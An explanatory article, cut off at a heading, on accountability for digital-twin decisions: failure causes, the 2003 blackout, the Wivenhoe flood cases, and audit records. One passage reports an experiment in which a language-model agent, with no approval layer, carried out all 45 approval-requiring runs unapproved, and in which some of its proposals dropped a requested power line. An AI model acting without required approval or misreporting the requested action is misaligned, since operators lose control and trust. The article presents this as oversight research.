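# Accountability for decisions based on digital twins: audit trails, responsibility and human override

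## What is a digital twin, and how does its output become a decision?

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, such as a power grid, a factory or a patient's heart, that takes in data from that system as it runs. Engineers, doctors and control-room staff use twins to estimate the system's current state, forecast what it will do next and decide how to respond. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, trace the idea to simulators that NASA planned in the 1960s to monitor the health of its Apollo spacecraft. The name dates from NASA planning documents of around 2010. Twins have since spread to wind farms, bridges, water networks and cancer care, and some send commands directly to the equipment.

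Any decision based on a digital twin involves a supplier that builds the model, an organisation that runs the physical system and employs its operator, and software that makes part of the choice. If the decision causes harm, somebody has to reconstruct how it was made and somebody has to answer for it. How hard that is depends a good deal on how the model's output led to action.

### What counts as a twin

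The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, and that is dynamically updated with data from that system, its physical counterpart. The model must also be able to predict, and it must inform decisions "that realize value". Prediction here means going beyond the data already in hand, so a live map of a power grid that forecasts nothing is not a digital twin, however detailed it is. Central to the definition is a two-way loop in which data flow from the physical counterpart to the model, and the model's output drives changes in the physical counterpart. Machines, people or both may handle either flow.

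Many engineers apply a stricter test, based on which way data flow automatically between a physical object and its digital representation. In a digital model, data do not flow automatically in either direction. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a computer-aided design model of a car. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the object to its representation but not back. A modern car's dashboard, for example, shows speed and mileage but does not change them. These engineers call a system a digital twin only if data flow automatically in both directions, so that a change in the digital object also changes the physical one.

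The two definitions differ on software that only gives advice. Under the strict definition it is a shadow, and Liu and David think that people use the word "twin" too loosely. *Missing Dimensions* (2026), by contrast, argues that a twin must be able to influence its counterpart but that automated control is not essential. Where people live inside the system, as in a building, it says the twin should offer them options and leave the choice to them. The wider definition is more useful for questions of accountability, because bad advice that a person follows can cut off a water supply just as a bad command can.

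De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues warn in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026) that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning as it spreads. They want it to mean a computational model that researchers can update, test against intervention and show to fail, not just a digital replica. For example, if a twin of a water network forecasts that "pressure in this district will stay above the minimum if the pump stops", an engineer can check the forecast by stopping the pump. A green light labelled "network healthy" is much harder to prove wrong, before or after an accident. One successful test is not enough because sensors, models and the physical counterpart all change, which is why the National Academies call for continual validation.

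### One turn of the loop

*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole cycle for a railway bridge, using simulated monitoring data. The cycle starts with sensors that record the bridge's vibrations. These are only indirect evidence of the bridge's true condition, which nobody can observe in full.

Neural networks, trained beforehand on simulated damage, then estimate from the recordings whether the bridge is damaged, where, and how severely. The twin combines this estimate with its previous one to compute the probability of each condition on a fixed list. In the paper's notation, this is p(Dₜ | Dₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, oₜ), the probability of condition D at time t given the condition one step earlier, the last action u and the new observation o. The true condition may not be the one with the highest probability.

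The twin then forecasts how those probabilities will change. Its transition model gives the probability of moving from each condition to each other condition under each possible action, so the twin can compare the bridge's likely future with and without a repair. It chooses an action using a policy, a rule that maps the estimated condition to the action with the best expected reward over the structure's remaining life. The reward is a score defined by the designers, and anything they leave out of it does not affect the choice. After somebody acts on the bridge, its condition changes, and new recordings start the cycle again.

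The scheme goes back to *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (2020), which models a twin and its physical counterpart as a single network of linked probabilities, with observation before action in every time step. Because of that order, an error in the measurement passes into the estimate, the forecast and the choice of action. Varetti and colleagues also let the transition probabilities change as evidence comes in. Identical readings can therefore lead to one action this year and a different one next year, so an investigator trying to explain a twin's decision needs the version of the model that was in use on the day.

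Water companies can run the same loop with EPANET, the standard hydraulic model of pipes, pumps and tanks, developed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), modern versions continuously recalibrate the model with live readings from the network's control system. Response speeds vary widely between fields; the National Academies define "real-time" as fractions of a second for automated engineering control and as minutes or hours for supporting a clinical decision. The most detailed models are often too slow for either, so engineers use a surrogate, a simplified model that imitates the detailed one and runs much faster.

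### Advising, proposing, acting

Twin output can be an estimate, a forecast, a recommendation or a command, and it becomes action in one of three ways.

In the first, the twin advises. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) calls twins "prescriptive" when they rank possible actions but execute none of them. A doctor might compare simulated therapies or dosages, then prescribe one of them or something the twin never listed.

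In the second, the twin proposes one specific action, a person approves it, and the software carries it out. *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes this as an intermediate level of autonomy, at which the twin also explains its reasoning. Liu and David have a related category, the human-supervised twin, which is technically able to control the physical system but doesn't have permission to. They distinguish it from the human-actuated twin, which has no means of control and issues work orders to people instead. A work order that the crew has no authority to refuse is closer to a command than to advice, even though it can look like advice on paper.

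In the third, the twin acts while a person watches. San and colleagues give the example of closed-loop insulin delivery, in which a device measures a patient's glucose and adjusts the dose by itself.

People decide less as a twin's role moves from advising to acting under supervision. When the twin advises, a person works out what to do. When it needs approval, a person only accepts or rejects its proposal. When it acts under supervision, the supervisor decides mostly by not intervening, which leaves little trace unless someone has arranged to record it. A single twin can also switch between these arrangements, for instance by acting alone until its uncertainty passes a threshold and then requesting approval.

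San and colleagues judge that digital twins in manufacturing and the process industries are already semi-autonomous, mostly through fixed rules and classical controllers, while those in health care largely just describe and diagnose. There seems to be little research on twins that rely on a person to supervise them or carry out the action. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025), a review of 80 studies of systems built from several twins, found four with human-supervised twins and three with human-actuated ones, typically in safety-critical settings.

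### What language models add

Since about 2023 engineers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to operate a twin's tools. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a Stuttgart dissertation, Xia (2026) describes how the twin represents the system's current state and provides services that software can call, while the language-model agent reads that state and calls those services to carry out a task. An operator can then ask for a result in ordinary words. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model may query a surrogate for a prediction, look up past operating data or issue a control action itself.

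Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WaterAdmin* that language models are too slow for real-time pump control, get stuck on mediocre solutions and may produce commands that are physically impossible or break safety limits. In their design, a language model turns event schedules, weather and human instructions into targets, such as expected demand, and a separate optimiser sets pump speeds and valve positions. In simulation, this used far less energy than EPANET's built-in rules. However, it broke the lower pressure limit of 20 psi, a failure customers notice at the tap, at a rate of about 15%, against 3% for the rules. The rules, though, exceeded the upper limit nearly all the time.

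*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) measured how often such an agent errs, using a twin of the Greek transmission grid. The language model only picks tools and fills in their arguments, while conventional solvers do all the calculation. A layer of ordinary software blocks any action with side effects until the operator approves it. Over 590 runs, the model completed 93.7% of its tasks and chose the right tool 96.5% of the time where tool choice was scored. With the same model but without this layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved, and the solvers' results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the answers.

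In three failed runs, the request named two power lines but the model proposed an action on only one. The layer held these proposals for approval just as it held the correct ones. An approval gate can show that somebody approved an action, but not that it was the action the operator had asked for. A test program played the operator, so the experiment did not test whether a person on a night shift would have spotted the missing line. The gated actions were a simulation and two forecasting jobs, none of which touches a circuit breaker. The model was small and ran on a single graphics card, and stronger models may well choose better.

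### The pump at 02:10

In an invented example, a water company's digital twin recommends stopping a pump at 02:10. One of the pressure sensors that feed the twin has sent the same value since 01:50, so the twin has been estimating the state of the network partly from an outdated reading. The operator on duty approves the recommendation after 40 seconds. The pump stops, and a district loses water.

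This is the second arrangement, in which the twin recommends an action and a person approves it. The water company is the operating organisation, and it bought the twin from a supplier. A steady reading may look normal at an hour when few people draw water. These facts don't establish whether the operator's screen marked the value as stale, whether 40 seconds was long enough to find out, or whether the supplier's software should have rejected the reading before making a recommendation.

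People in the district will ask who was responsible for the outage, and they may mean different things by "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, starting from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In the simplest sense, being responsible for something means having helped to cause it. The frozen sensor, the twin's recommendation and the operator's approval all helped to cause the outage, but that alone does not show that anybody was at fault.

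Responsibility for a task belongs to a role and exists before anything goes wrong. The operator's job that night includes checking a recommendation before approving it. Software can have tasks too, and the twin's is to estimate pressures. But Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. If the water regulator summons the company's managers to explain the outage and can penalise them for it, the managers are accountable to the regulator, even if they did everything properly.

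Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, could have chosen otherwise and were in a position to foresee it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or a standard of care. A maintenance manager who knew that this type of sensor tends to freeze, and put off replacing it to save money, would be a better candidate for blame than an operator who had no means of knowing.

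Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and its conditions depend on the jurisdiction. In a negligence claim under common law, a laundry that lost a day's trade would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the duty covers.

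## How do decisions based on a digital twin go wrong?

Decisions based on a digital twin go wrong for five common reasons: a sensor gives bad data, like the frozen pressure sensor in the pump example; the model no longer matches its physical counterpart; someone uses the model in conditions where nobody has validated it; the operator sees a result without its uncertainty; or someone makes a manual change without recording it. A blackout in 2003 and a flood in 2011 show how these faults combine. The software in both cases served much the same purpose as a digital twin, though nobody called it one.

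### Five causes

Stale or faulty data do the most damage when they look normal. Software commonly checks that a reading lies within a plausible range, but a pressure sensor stuck at 45 psi passes that check every time. Comparing the reading's timestamp with the current time may expose the fault, unless the device keeps putting new timestamps on the old value. The software can also look for readings that never vary, but a check sensitive enough to catch the stuck sensor may also flag healthy ones at night, when pressure may barely change.

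A digital twin can stop matching the physical system even when every sensor works. Water pipes, for example, grow rougher with age. Engineers describe their smoothness with a coefficient, C, and in the Hazen-Williams formula, a standard rule for water pipes, the pressure lost to friction is proportional to 1/C^1.852. If C has fallen from 130 to 100 since the last calibration, the pipe loses about 63% more pressure at a given flow than the twin predicts. Automatic recalibration can hide this error. If the software can adjust only its estimate of customers' demand, it will raise that estimate until the model fits the readings, leaving the demand estimate too high and C out of date.

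Under the UK government's guidance *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), a twin should mimic its counterpart "within a validation envelope", meaning a limited range of conditions. Suppose engineers fit a straight-line surrogate model to the pressure loss in a pipe at flows between 20 and 40 litres per second, where the real loss rises from 1 to 4 metres of water. Firefighters then open the hydrants, and the flow reaches 80 litres per second. Because friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, the real loss is about 16 metres, but the surrogate gives 10. Unless somebody has programmed a warning, nothing on the screen shows that this figure is less reliable than any other.

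Even when a twin calculates uncertainty properly, the operator may not see it. Suppose a twin forecasts a pressure of 22 psi in a district where the minimum is 20, with a standard deviation of 2 psi. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of falling below the minimum is about 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 psi, it would be about 0.003%. An operator who sees only "22 psi" in green can't tell the two cases apart.

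Undocumented manual changes are often sensible when they are made. A technician who is replacing the level sensor in a tank enters a fixed level of 3.2 metres so that the twin can keep running. If she goes off shift without removing or recording it, the twin's plans will be based on a level of 3.2 metres, whatever the pumps do. An investigator who later finds the steady reading may well blame the new sensor.

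### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The software closest to a digital twin was a state estimator. It combines live measurements from part of a power grid with a mathematical model of the whole grid to calculate voltages and power flows everywhere, including places with no meter. The textbook version finds the state x that minimises Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ², where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the model implies for it and σᵢ is the meter's expected error. Another program, contingency analysis, starts from the estimated state and simulates the loss of one line or power station after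 another to find which loss would overload the rest. If the model shows a line as in service when it is out, no state fits the measurements well, and the estimator gives a poor solution or none.

This happened twice that afternoon at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated grid reliability for an area that included FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch. One line was out of service, but the model had the wrong status for it because nobody had yet set up the automatic link between them. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

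Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and shut down at 14:02. It lay in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and its status did not reach MISO's model automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to solve the model with the line switched on. A telephone call to the neighbouring coordinator cleared up the mistake. Both programs were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade. According to the Task Force's simulations, losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network, so it mattered only because it disabled the model.

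FirstEnergy had meanwhile lost its alarms. The last valid one arrived at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and incoming data piled up until they overflowed its memory. The server running it failed at 14:41. The stalled software moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed that every process was running, and the staff believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The system had no alarm to signal this failure, and the control room operators did not know that anything had failed. The IT staff did not check with them.

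Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines hit overgrown trees and shut down, though none was loaded beyond its emergency rating. The operators heard no alarm and assumed all was well. They could still have found the evidence, because the rest of the control system was still collecting mostly valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to a neighbouring utility, AEP. But an operator would have had to go through many screens by hand, and screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. Several paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line, and the Task Force found no sign that anybody noticed.

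AEP telephoned FirstEnergy's control room at 14:32 to report that a line shared by the two companies had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no record of this and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Later calls from a nuclear plant, MISO and others did not change the operators' view of the grid either, because the operators judged these current reports against outdated information.

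Just before the 15:05 failure, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Afterwards it no longer met that standard, and industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to return it to a safe condition. FirstEnergy ran no contingency analysis, partly because its staff did not know that the line had failed and partly because the company did not routinely run such studies. MISO was supposed to catch such oversights, but its own model was down for unrelated reasons.

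An entry in one FirstEnergy operator's log, timed at 14:14, mentions the loss of alarms. The Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If he wrote it then, he knew about the failure almost immediately and apparently told nobody. If he added it later, the entry is not evidence of what anyone knew at 14:14. An investigator judging his conduct would need to know when he wrote the entry, but could not tell from the log.

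In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), then the industry's voluntary standards body, traced the causes of the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. It rejected the idea that the blackout resulted from events such as "the alarm processor failed". The details support NERC's view, since FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, though not in the same way, and MISO regarded its estimator and contingency analysis as still under development that August.

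### Wivenhoe Dam and the Brisbane flood

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011 four engineers took turns operating it during extremely heavy rain. They used a real-time flood model to estimate how much water would flow into the lake, then decided how far to open the gates. In digital twin terms, the model was advisory because the engineers made the decisions.

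A manual set out four strategies, and the choice among them depended mainly on how high the engineers expected the lake to rise. Strategy W1 kept rural bridges downstream open for as long as possible. W2 was a transition between W1 and W3. W3 gave priority to keeping the city dry by holding the river's flow below 4,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill, just upstream of the urban area. W4 applied once the engineers predicted a lake level above 74 metres, and it put the dam's safety first and set no limit on releases.

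The engineers could run the model using only rain that had already fallen, which they called "rain on the ground", or they could add forecast rain. The manual's instructions were to use the best forecasts available. The engineers later testified that they rarely considered forecast rain when choosing a strategy, because they thought the forecasts were unreliable. But running the model on fallen rain alone is itself a forecast that the rain is about to stop.

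According to the engineers' own report, five of the official forecasts, covering 8 to 11 January, underestimated the rain by an average of 225%, presumably as a share of the forecast amount. On 11 January, heavy rain also fell directly on the lake, which had no rain gauges. The senior engineer estimated it at about 610 millimetres in nine hours.

That morning the engineers moved to W4. By evening they were releasing 7,500 cubic metres per second, and the river flooded large parts of Brisbane and neighbouring Ipswich. The Supreme Court of New South Wales later attributed between 39% and 51% of the recorded peak flow at Moggill to water from the dam (*Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority*, 2019).

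### A decision history written afterwards

The Queensland government set up a commission of inquiry, which had to establish what strategy the engineers had followed and when. In March 2011 the dam's owner, Seqwater, published a flood report written largely by the engineers. According to it, they had moved straight from W1 to W3 at 8:00 on 8 January. Expert reviewers raised no concerns about that account, and the commission relied on it in its interim findings. In January 2012 *The Australian* newspaper drew attention to documents that suggested a different history, and the commission held ten more days of hearings.

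Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC*, a legal opinion on whether the engineers had committed any offence, sets out the competing versions:

| Document (2011) | Move to W2 | Move to W3 | Move to W4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the manual, 15 January | 8:00, 8 January | about 18:00, 8 January | about 9:00, 11 January |
| Strategy log, 15 January | about 15:30, 9 January | by 21:04, 9 January | between 6:12 and 12:00, 11 January |
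| Briefing for the minister, 16 January | by 19:00, 9 January | by 6:30, 10 January | by 8:00, 11 January |
| Flood report, 2 March | never | 8:00, 8 January | 8:00, 11 January |

The commission concluded that W3 had begun at about 19:00 on 9 January, 35 hours later than the flood report stated. None of the situation reports and log entries it examined from that period mentioned W3. An entry at 15:30 on 9 January put operations at "the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2".

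The data on gate operations could not show what the engineers were trying to achieve. Until the morning of 10 January, releases stayed below 1,900 cubic metres per second, which both strategies W1 and W3 allowed, and the commission called the releases "intractably neutral". The engineer who drafted the flood report nevertheless inferred the strategies from such data. He assumed that the team had complied with the manual and looked for the strategy changes that would make this true. The commission called this method "inherently flawed". It found that two of the engineers knew the report was misleading and that a third had grounds to suspect it, and it referred them to the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission.

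Jerrard, advising that body, came to a more sympathetic conclusion, because the manual contradicted itself. A flowchart on page 23 prescribed W2 as long as the engineers expected the river to stay below 3,500 cubic metres per second at Lowood, a gauge nearer the dam, and below 4,000 at Moggill. They expected this on 8 January. But the definition of W2 on page 27 forbade them to raise the flow above its natural peak, which was about 530 at Lowood. To comply, they would have had to cut releases from around 1,000 to 153 or less. The manual also called for them to empty the stored floodwater within seven days, which by one engineer's calculation needed releases of at least 680.

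An engineer who followed the flowchart could therefore have honestly believed he was in W2, then read page 27 weeks later and honestly decided that it must have been W3. Jerrard thought that the engineers had concentrated on the manual's objectives and neglected to name a strategy. He found no evidence of a crime or official misconduct and advised against further action. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make it any clearer which strategy the engineers were using. The commission recommended that the operators keep an accurate record of their reasons for key decisions.

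### Two courts

Rodriguez & Sons, a sports shop that had flooded, led a class action for about 6,870 people and businesses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the engineers had been negligent. They had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required, or given the city the required priority over rural bridges. The judge saw these as systemic failures to apply a manual the engineers had drafted themselves, not as mistakes made under pressure.

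The shop also had to show that better decisions would have kept it from flooding, which required more modelling. Its expert simulated other ways of operating the dam that released water early when rain was forecast. The judge accepted that three of these simulations showed what a reasonably competent engineer would have done. From these and a hydraulic model of the river, he concluded that the shop would not have flooded.

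Each employer was liable for its own staff. Seqwater employed two of the engineers, the State of Queensland employed one, and SunWater, a company that Seqwater had hired to manage floods, employed the senior engineer. The same court later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State.

SunWater and the State then settled, and a judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn. Seqwater continued its appeal and won. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal agreed that the manual required the engineers to take forecast rain into account. But the trial judge had also held that they must choose a strategy by predicting how high the lake would rise if they released no water. His findings of breach for 6 to 9 January depended on this method, and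 the appeal judges found nothing in the manual that required it.

The Court of Appeal also applied a more lenient legal test. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if it acts so unreasonably that no such authority could properly consider the action reasonable. Seqwater's engineers had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for another company. The court held that this was not unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable, even if it departed from the manual. It dismissed the claim against Seqwater, the only body licensed to control releases into the river.

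Engineers still disagree about whether forecasts would have helped. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam* reports that government and consultant experts considered forecasts too uncertain to use and argued that ignoring them had produced close to the best possible result. A later revision of the manual dropped the requirement to use them. That change may be sound engineering, but the requirement was in force in 2011 and the dam's engineers were not following it.

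### Failures of systems sold as digital twins

There is much less public evidence about failures of products sold as digital twins. In November 2026 the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research published a policy brief, *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?* It draws on an event where experts from universities, industry and government discussed twins of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites. According to the University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026), the participants identified poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, overreliance on automated outputs and a lack of skills among users. They regarded these as systemic failures rather than isolated technical glitches.

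The brief calls on governments and standards bodies to set minimum requirements for data and to clarify who is legally and operationally accountable. It recommends the strictest rules where a wrong output could kill people, cut off essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage. It also recommends that asset owners keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real asset, and it asks researchers, funders and professional bodies to develop practical safeguards and train people to use them. These recommendations would have addressed weaknesses in Ohio and at Wivenhoe, but they rest on expert judgement. The university's announcement mentions twins in use on the Isle of Wight and on a railway bridge near Stafford but no twin that has failed.

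In a case study published in *Industry 4.0*, Lauriault and Theus (2024) looked for the records that an investigation would need from Imagining Canada's Digital Twin, a Carleton University project for the construction and building-management industry. They interviewed the people involved, inventoried software and data, and traced contracts. They found many undocumented agreements between asset owners and researchers, and contracts for building models did not specify who owned the data. One company supplied the sensors and another analysed the readings. The university had outsourced this work partly for insurance reasons, because it was concerned that an automated action might cause material loss.

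Lauriault and Theus write that "we do not yet see the evidentiary trail" for the actions themselves. They call their observations preliminary. They found that the project had no two-way link between model and buildings, so the trail may be missing partly because the system did little automatically. The confusion over contracts and data ownership is more worrying because it would hamper an investigation into bad advice as much as one into a bad command.

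Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) reviewed existing surveys of the field in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*. The general risks they describe include lost synchronisation between a twin and its counterpart, operators who misread outputs or respond too slowly, and audit mechanisms too weak to trace what happened. They do not tie these risks to particular accidents.

Twins may fail more often than the public cases suggest. The details of the Ohio and Brisbane cases are public because the damage was enormous, governments ordered investigations, and in Brisbane thousands of people sued. A factory that loses a day's production to a bad forecast has little reason to publicize it, and if the loss looks like an ordinary equipment fault, its managers may never learn that the twin was involved.

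## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

To reconstruct a decision based on a digital twin, an investigator needs to know which data and which model the twin used, what the operator saw, who approved the action and why, and what happened next. Most control software keeps a log, a list of time-stamped entries such as "02:10:00 recommendation issued" and "02:10:40 approved". A decision record collects all the information about one decision, including facts that software rarely logs, such as the operator's reasons. An audit trail links the decision records and protects them against later changes. In the invented pump example, where the twin runs every five minutes, the audit trail would show that the frozen reading used for the 02:10 decision had also been used in the runs at 01:55, 02:00 and 02:05.

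A company can keep a very long log without recording its decisions. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, argue that the audit logs of AI agents may list every call the software made but not why it chose a particular service or who had authorised the call. Their proposed architecture for fixing this is untested, but the same problem arose at Wivenhoe Dam, where good data on the gates could not show which strategy the engineers were following.

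### The fields of a decision record

For the pump decision, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data with quality flags | Sensor 17: 45 psi, measured 01:50, status "uncertain" | Whether the data were sound |
| Synchronised time | Recommendation 02:10:00, approval 02:10:40 | The order of events |
| The twin's state | Estimated pressures and flows from the 02:05 run | Where the calculation started |
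| Model and calibration version | Model 4.2, calibration of 3 November | Which model to examine |
| Solver settings and random seed | Tolerance 0.001, seed 8841 | Whether a replay should match |
| Output with uncertainty | Stop pump 3; lowest pressure 24 psi, standard deviation 3 | How risky the action looked |
| Alternatives | Keep running; slow to 60% | What else was possible |
| Operator's screen | "24 psi" in green, no mark on sensor 17 | What the operator could have known |
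| Authorisation and reason | Night operator: "low demand, routine" | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Command sent | "Stop" to pump 3, 02:10:41 | Whether it matched the approval |
| Physical result | Pump stopped 02:10:44; district below 20 psi from 02:16 | Whether the action had the predicted effect |

Quality flags often exist already. OPC UA, a common protocol for industrial equipment, can send each value with a status code and the times at which the device measured it and the server received it. One status code means that the value is no longer being updated. A company loses this information if it copies only the values into its database.

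The clocks of the systems that keep the records need to agree to within much less than the time between the events being reconstructed. If the control room's clock runs a minute behind the digital twin's, an approval given 40 seconds after a recommendation appears to come 20 seconds before it. The task force on the 2003 North American blackout recommended synchronised recorders after its investigators had struggled to put thousands of data items in chronological order.

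The twin's earlier state must be recorded because many twins, like the railway-bridge twin of Varetti and colleagues, start each estimate from the previous one. Someone who has the new readings but not the old estimate can't repeat the calculation. The calibration also needs its own version number, because if software adjusts a model's pipe roughness every night, "model 4.2" may refer to a slightly different model each morning.

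Solver settings must be recorded because they can change the answer. A hydraulic solver improves its solution step by step and stops when the remaining changes are small enough. By default, EPANET stops when the total change in flow falls below 0.1% of the total flow, and a looser tolerance gives a rougher answer. If a twin tests an action against randomly generated scenarios, such as 100 possible patterns of demand, the random number generator and its seed must also be recorded so that the software can produce the same 100 patterns again.

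The record needs separate fields for the twin's output and for what the operator saw on the screen. In the example, the twin's figures imply a 9% chance that pressure will fall below the 20 psi minimum, but the operator saw only "24 psi" in green. An image of the screen preserves what was displayed and takes up perhaps half a megabyte. Saving the data behind the display takes less space, but somebody must also keep the display software to redraw the screen. Neither method shows that the operator looked at the number.

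A shared login makes the authorisation field nearly useless, because an entry such as "control room 2" doesn't identify the person who can explain the decision to a regulator. The same problem arises when software acts on someone's behalf. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

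The operator has to record the reason for a decision when making it. The opinion essay *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) proposes a "decision receipt" that states what was decided, by whose authority and why, with links to the evidence. It says institutions should write the receipt as part of making the decision, while the reasons and doubts are still clear. But an operator who must write a paragraph for each of 60 routine approvals a night will soon paste in the same text each time. A short menu of reasons for routine approvals, with free text for overrides and high-risk actions, seems more realistic.

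The last two fields should be separate because equipment can fail to carry out a command. If the record also includes the operator's original request, comparing that request with the command would reveal an omission like the missing power line in the experiment by Mylonas and colleagues.

### The missing field that hides the frozen sensor

Suppose the company's database keeps only each value and the time it arrived. The entry for sensor 17 then reads "45 psi, 02:10:00", and nothing looks wrong. If the database also kept the time of measurement, anyone could see that the reading was already 20 minutes old when it arrived.

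If the sensor puts new timestamps on an old value, the record also needs the sensor's recent history, which would show that the reading had not changed.

Many industrial databases save space by storing a reading only when it changes, so a frozen pressure sensor and a steady pressure both produce no new entries. Occasionally recording "sensor checked, value unchanged" distinguishes the two if the check involves a fresh measurement.

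The screen field then shows whether the operator had any warning that the reading was stale.

### The decision as a provenance graph

Individual fields don't show how one thing led to another. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for recording these connections. It has three main building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a sensor reading, a model file or a command. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

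PROV joins these with named relations, most of which point backwards in time, from a result to its origin. Here is the pump decision, with entities in square brackets, activities in round brackets and agents in braces:

```
[stop command]
   | wasGeneratedBy
   v
(approval, 02:10:40) --wasAssociatedWith--> {operator}
   |                                            | actedOnBehalfOf
   | used                                       v
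   v                                        {water company}
[screen display]
   | wasDerivedFrom
   v
[recommendation: stop pump 3]
   | wasGeneratedBy
   v
(twin run, 02:10:00) --wasAssociatedWith--> {twin software}
   |
   | used
   +--> [sensor 17: 45 psi, measured 01:50]
   |
   +--> [model 4.2] --wasAttributedTo--> {supplier}
```

An investigator can trace the stop command back to the old reading in five steps. Following the arrows the other way is just as useful. Once the company knows that sensor 17 froze, it can search for every activity that used its readings since 01:50 and find the other decisions that may need review. Srivastava and Bunge ask institutions to do this when they discover an error in a map or a data set.

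The graph shows that the twin used the reading, but the twin also used several hundred others, and the graph does not show which ones mattered. To find out whether this one did, somebody has to rerun the twin with a corrected pressure and see whether it still recommends stopping the pump. PROV also defines responsibility more loosely than lawyers and philosophers do. It allows software to be a responsible agent, which in the terms of Porter and colleagues can mean only that the software had a task or helped to cause the result.

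### Keeping the model that was wrong

After the outage, the supplier finds that model 4.2 accepted stale readings and releases version 4.3. The company should install 4.3 but keep 4.2. If 4.3 overwrites 4.2, an investigator who reruns the decision gets a sensible recommendation and may conclude that the operator ignored it. In PROV terms, the two versions are separate entities, and 4.3 is a revision of 4.2.

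Srivastava and Bunge give the example of a city that discovers an error in the drainage map it used during a flood. They argue that the city should correct its digital twin but keep the faulty map in the record of the decision, with the correction beside it. The record should also separate what the institution knew, what reached the official and what the official could reasonably have checked, to distinguish an error that nobody could have found from a warning that somebody ignored.

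Databases can support this by storing both when each fact was true and when it was recorded. Suppose a technician repairs sensor 17 at 09:00 and the device uploads the true readings from its internal memory, including 31 psi at 02:05. A database that stores only when facts were true now shows 31 psi at 02:05, as if the twin had received the correct reading and not used it. With both times, an investigator can retrieve the data as they stood at 02:10 and get 45 psi. The recording time would also have established when FirstEnergy's operator wrote his log entry about the lost alarms in 2003.

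### Why a replay can fail

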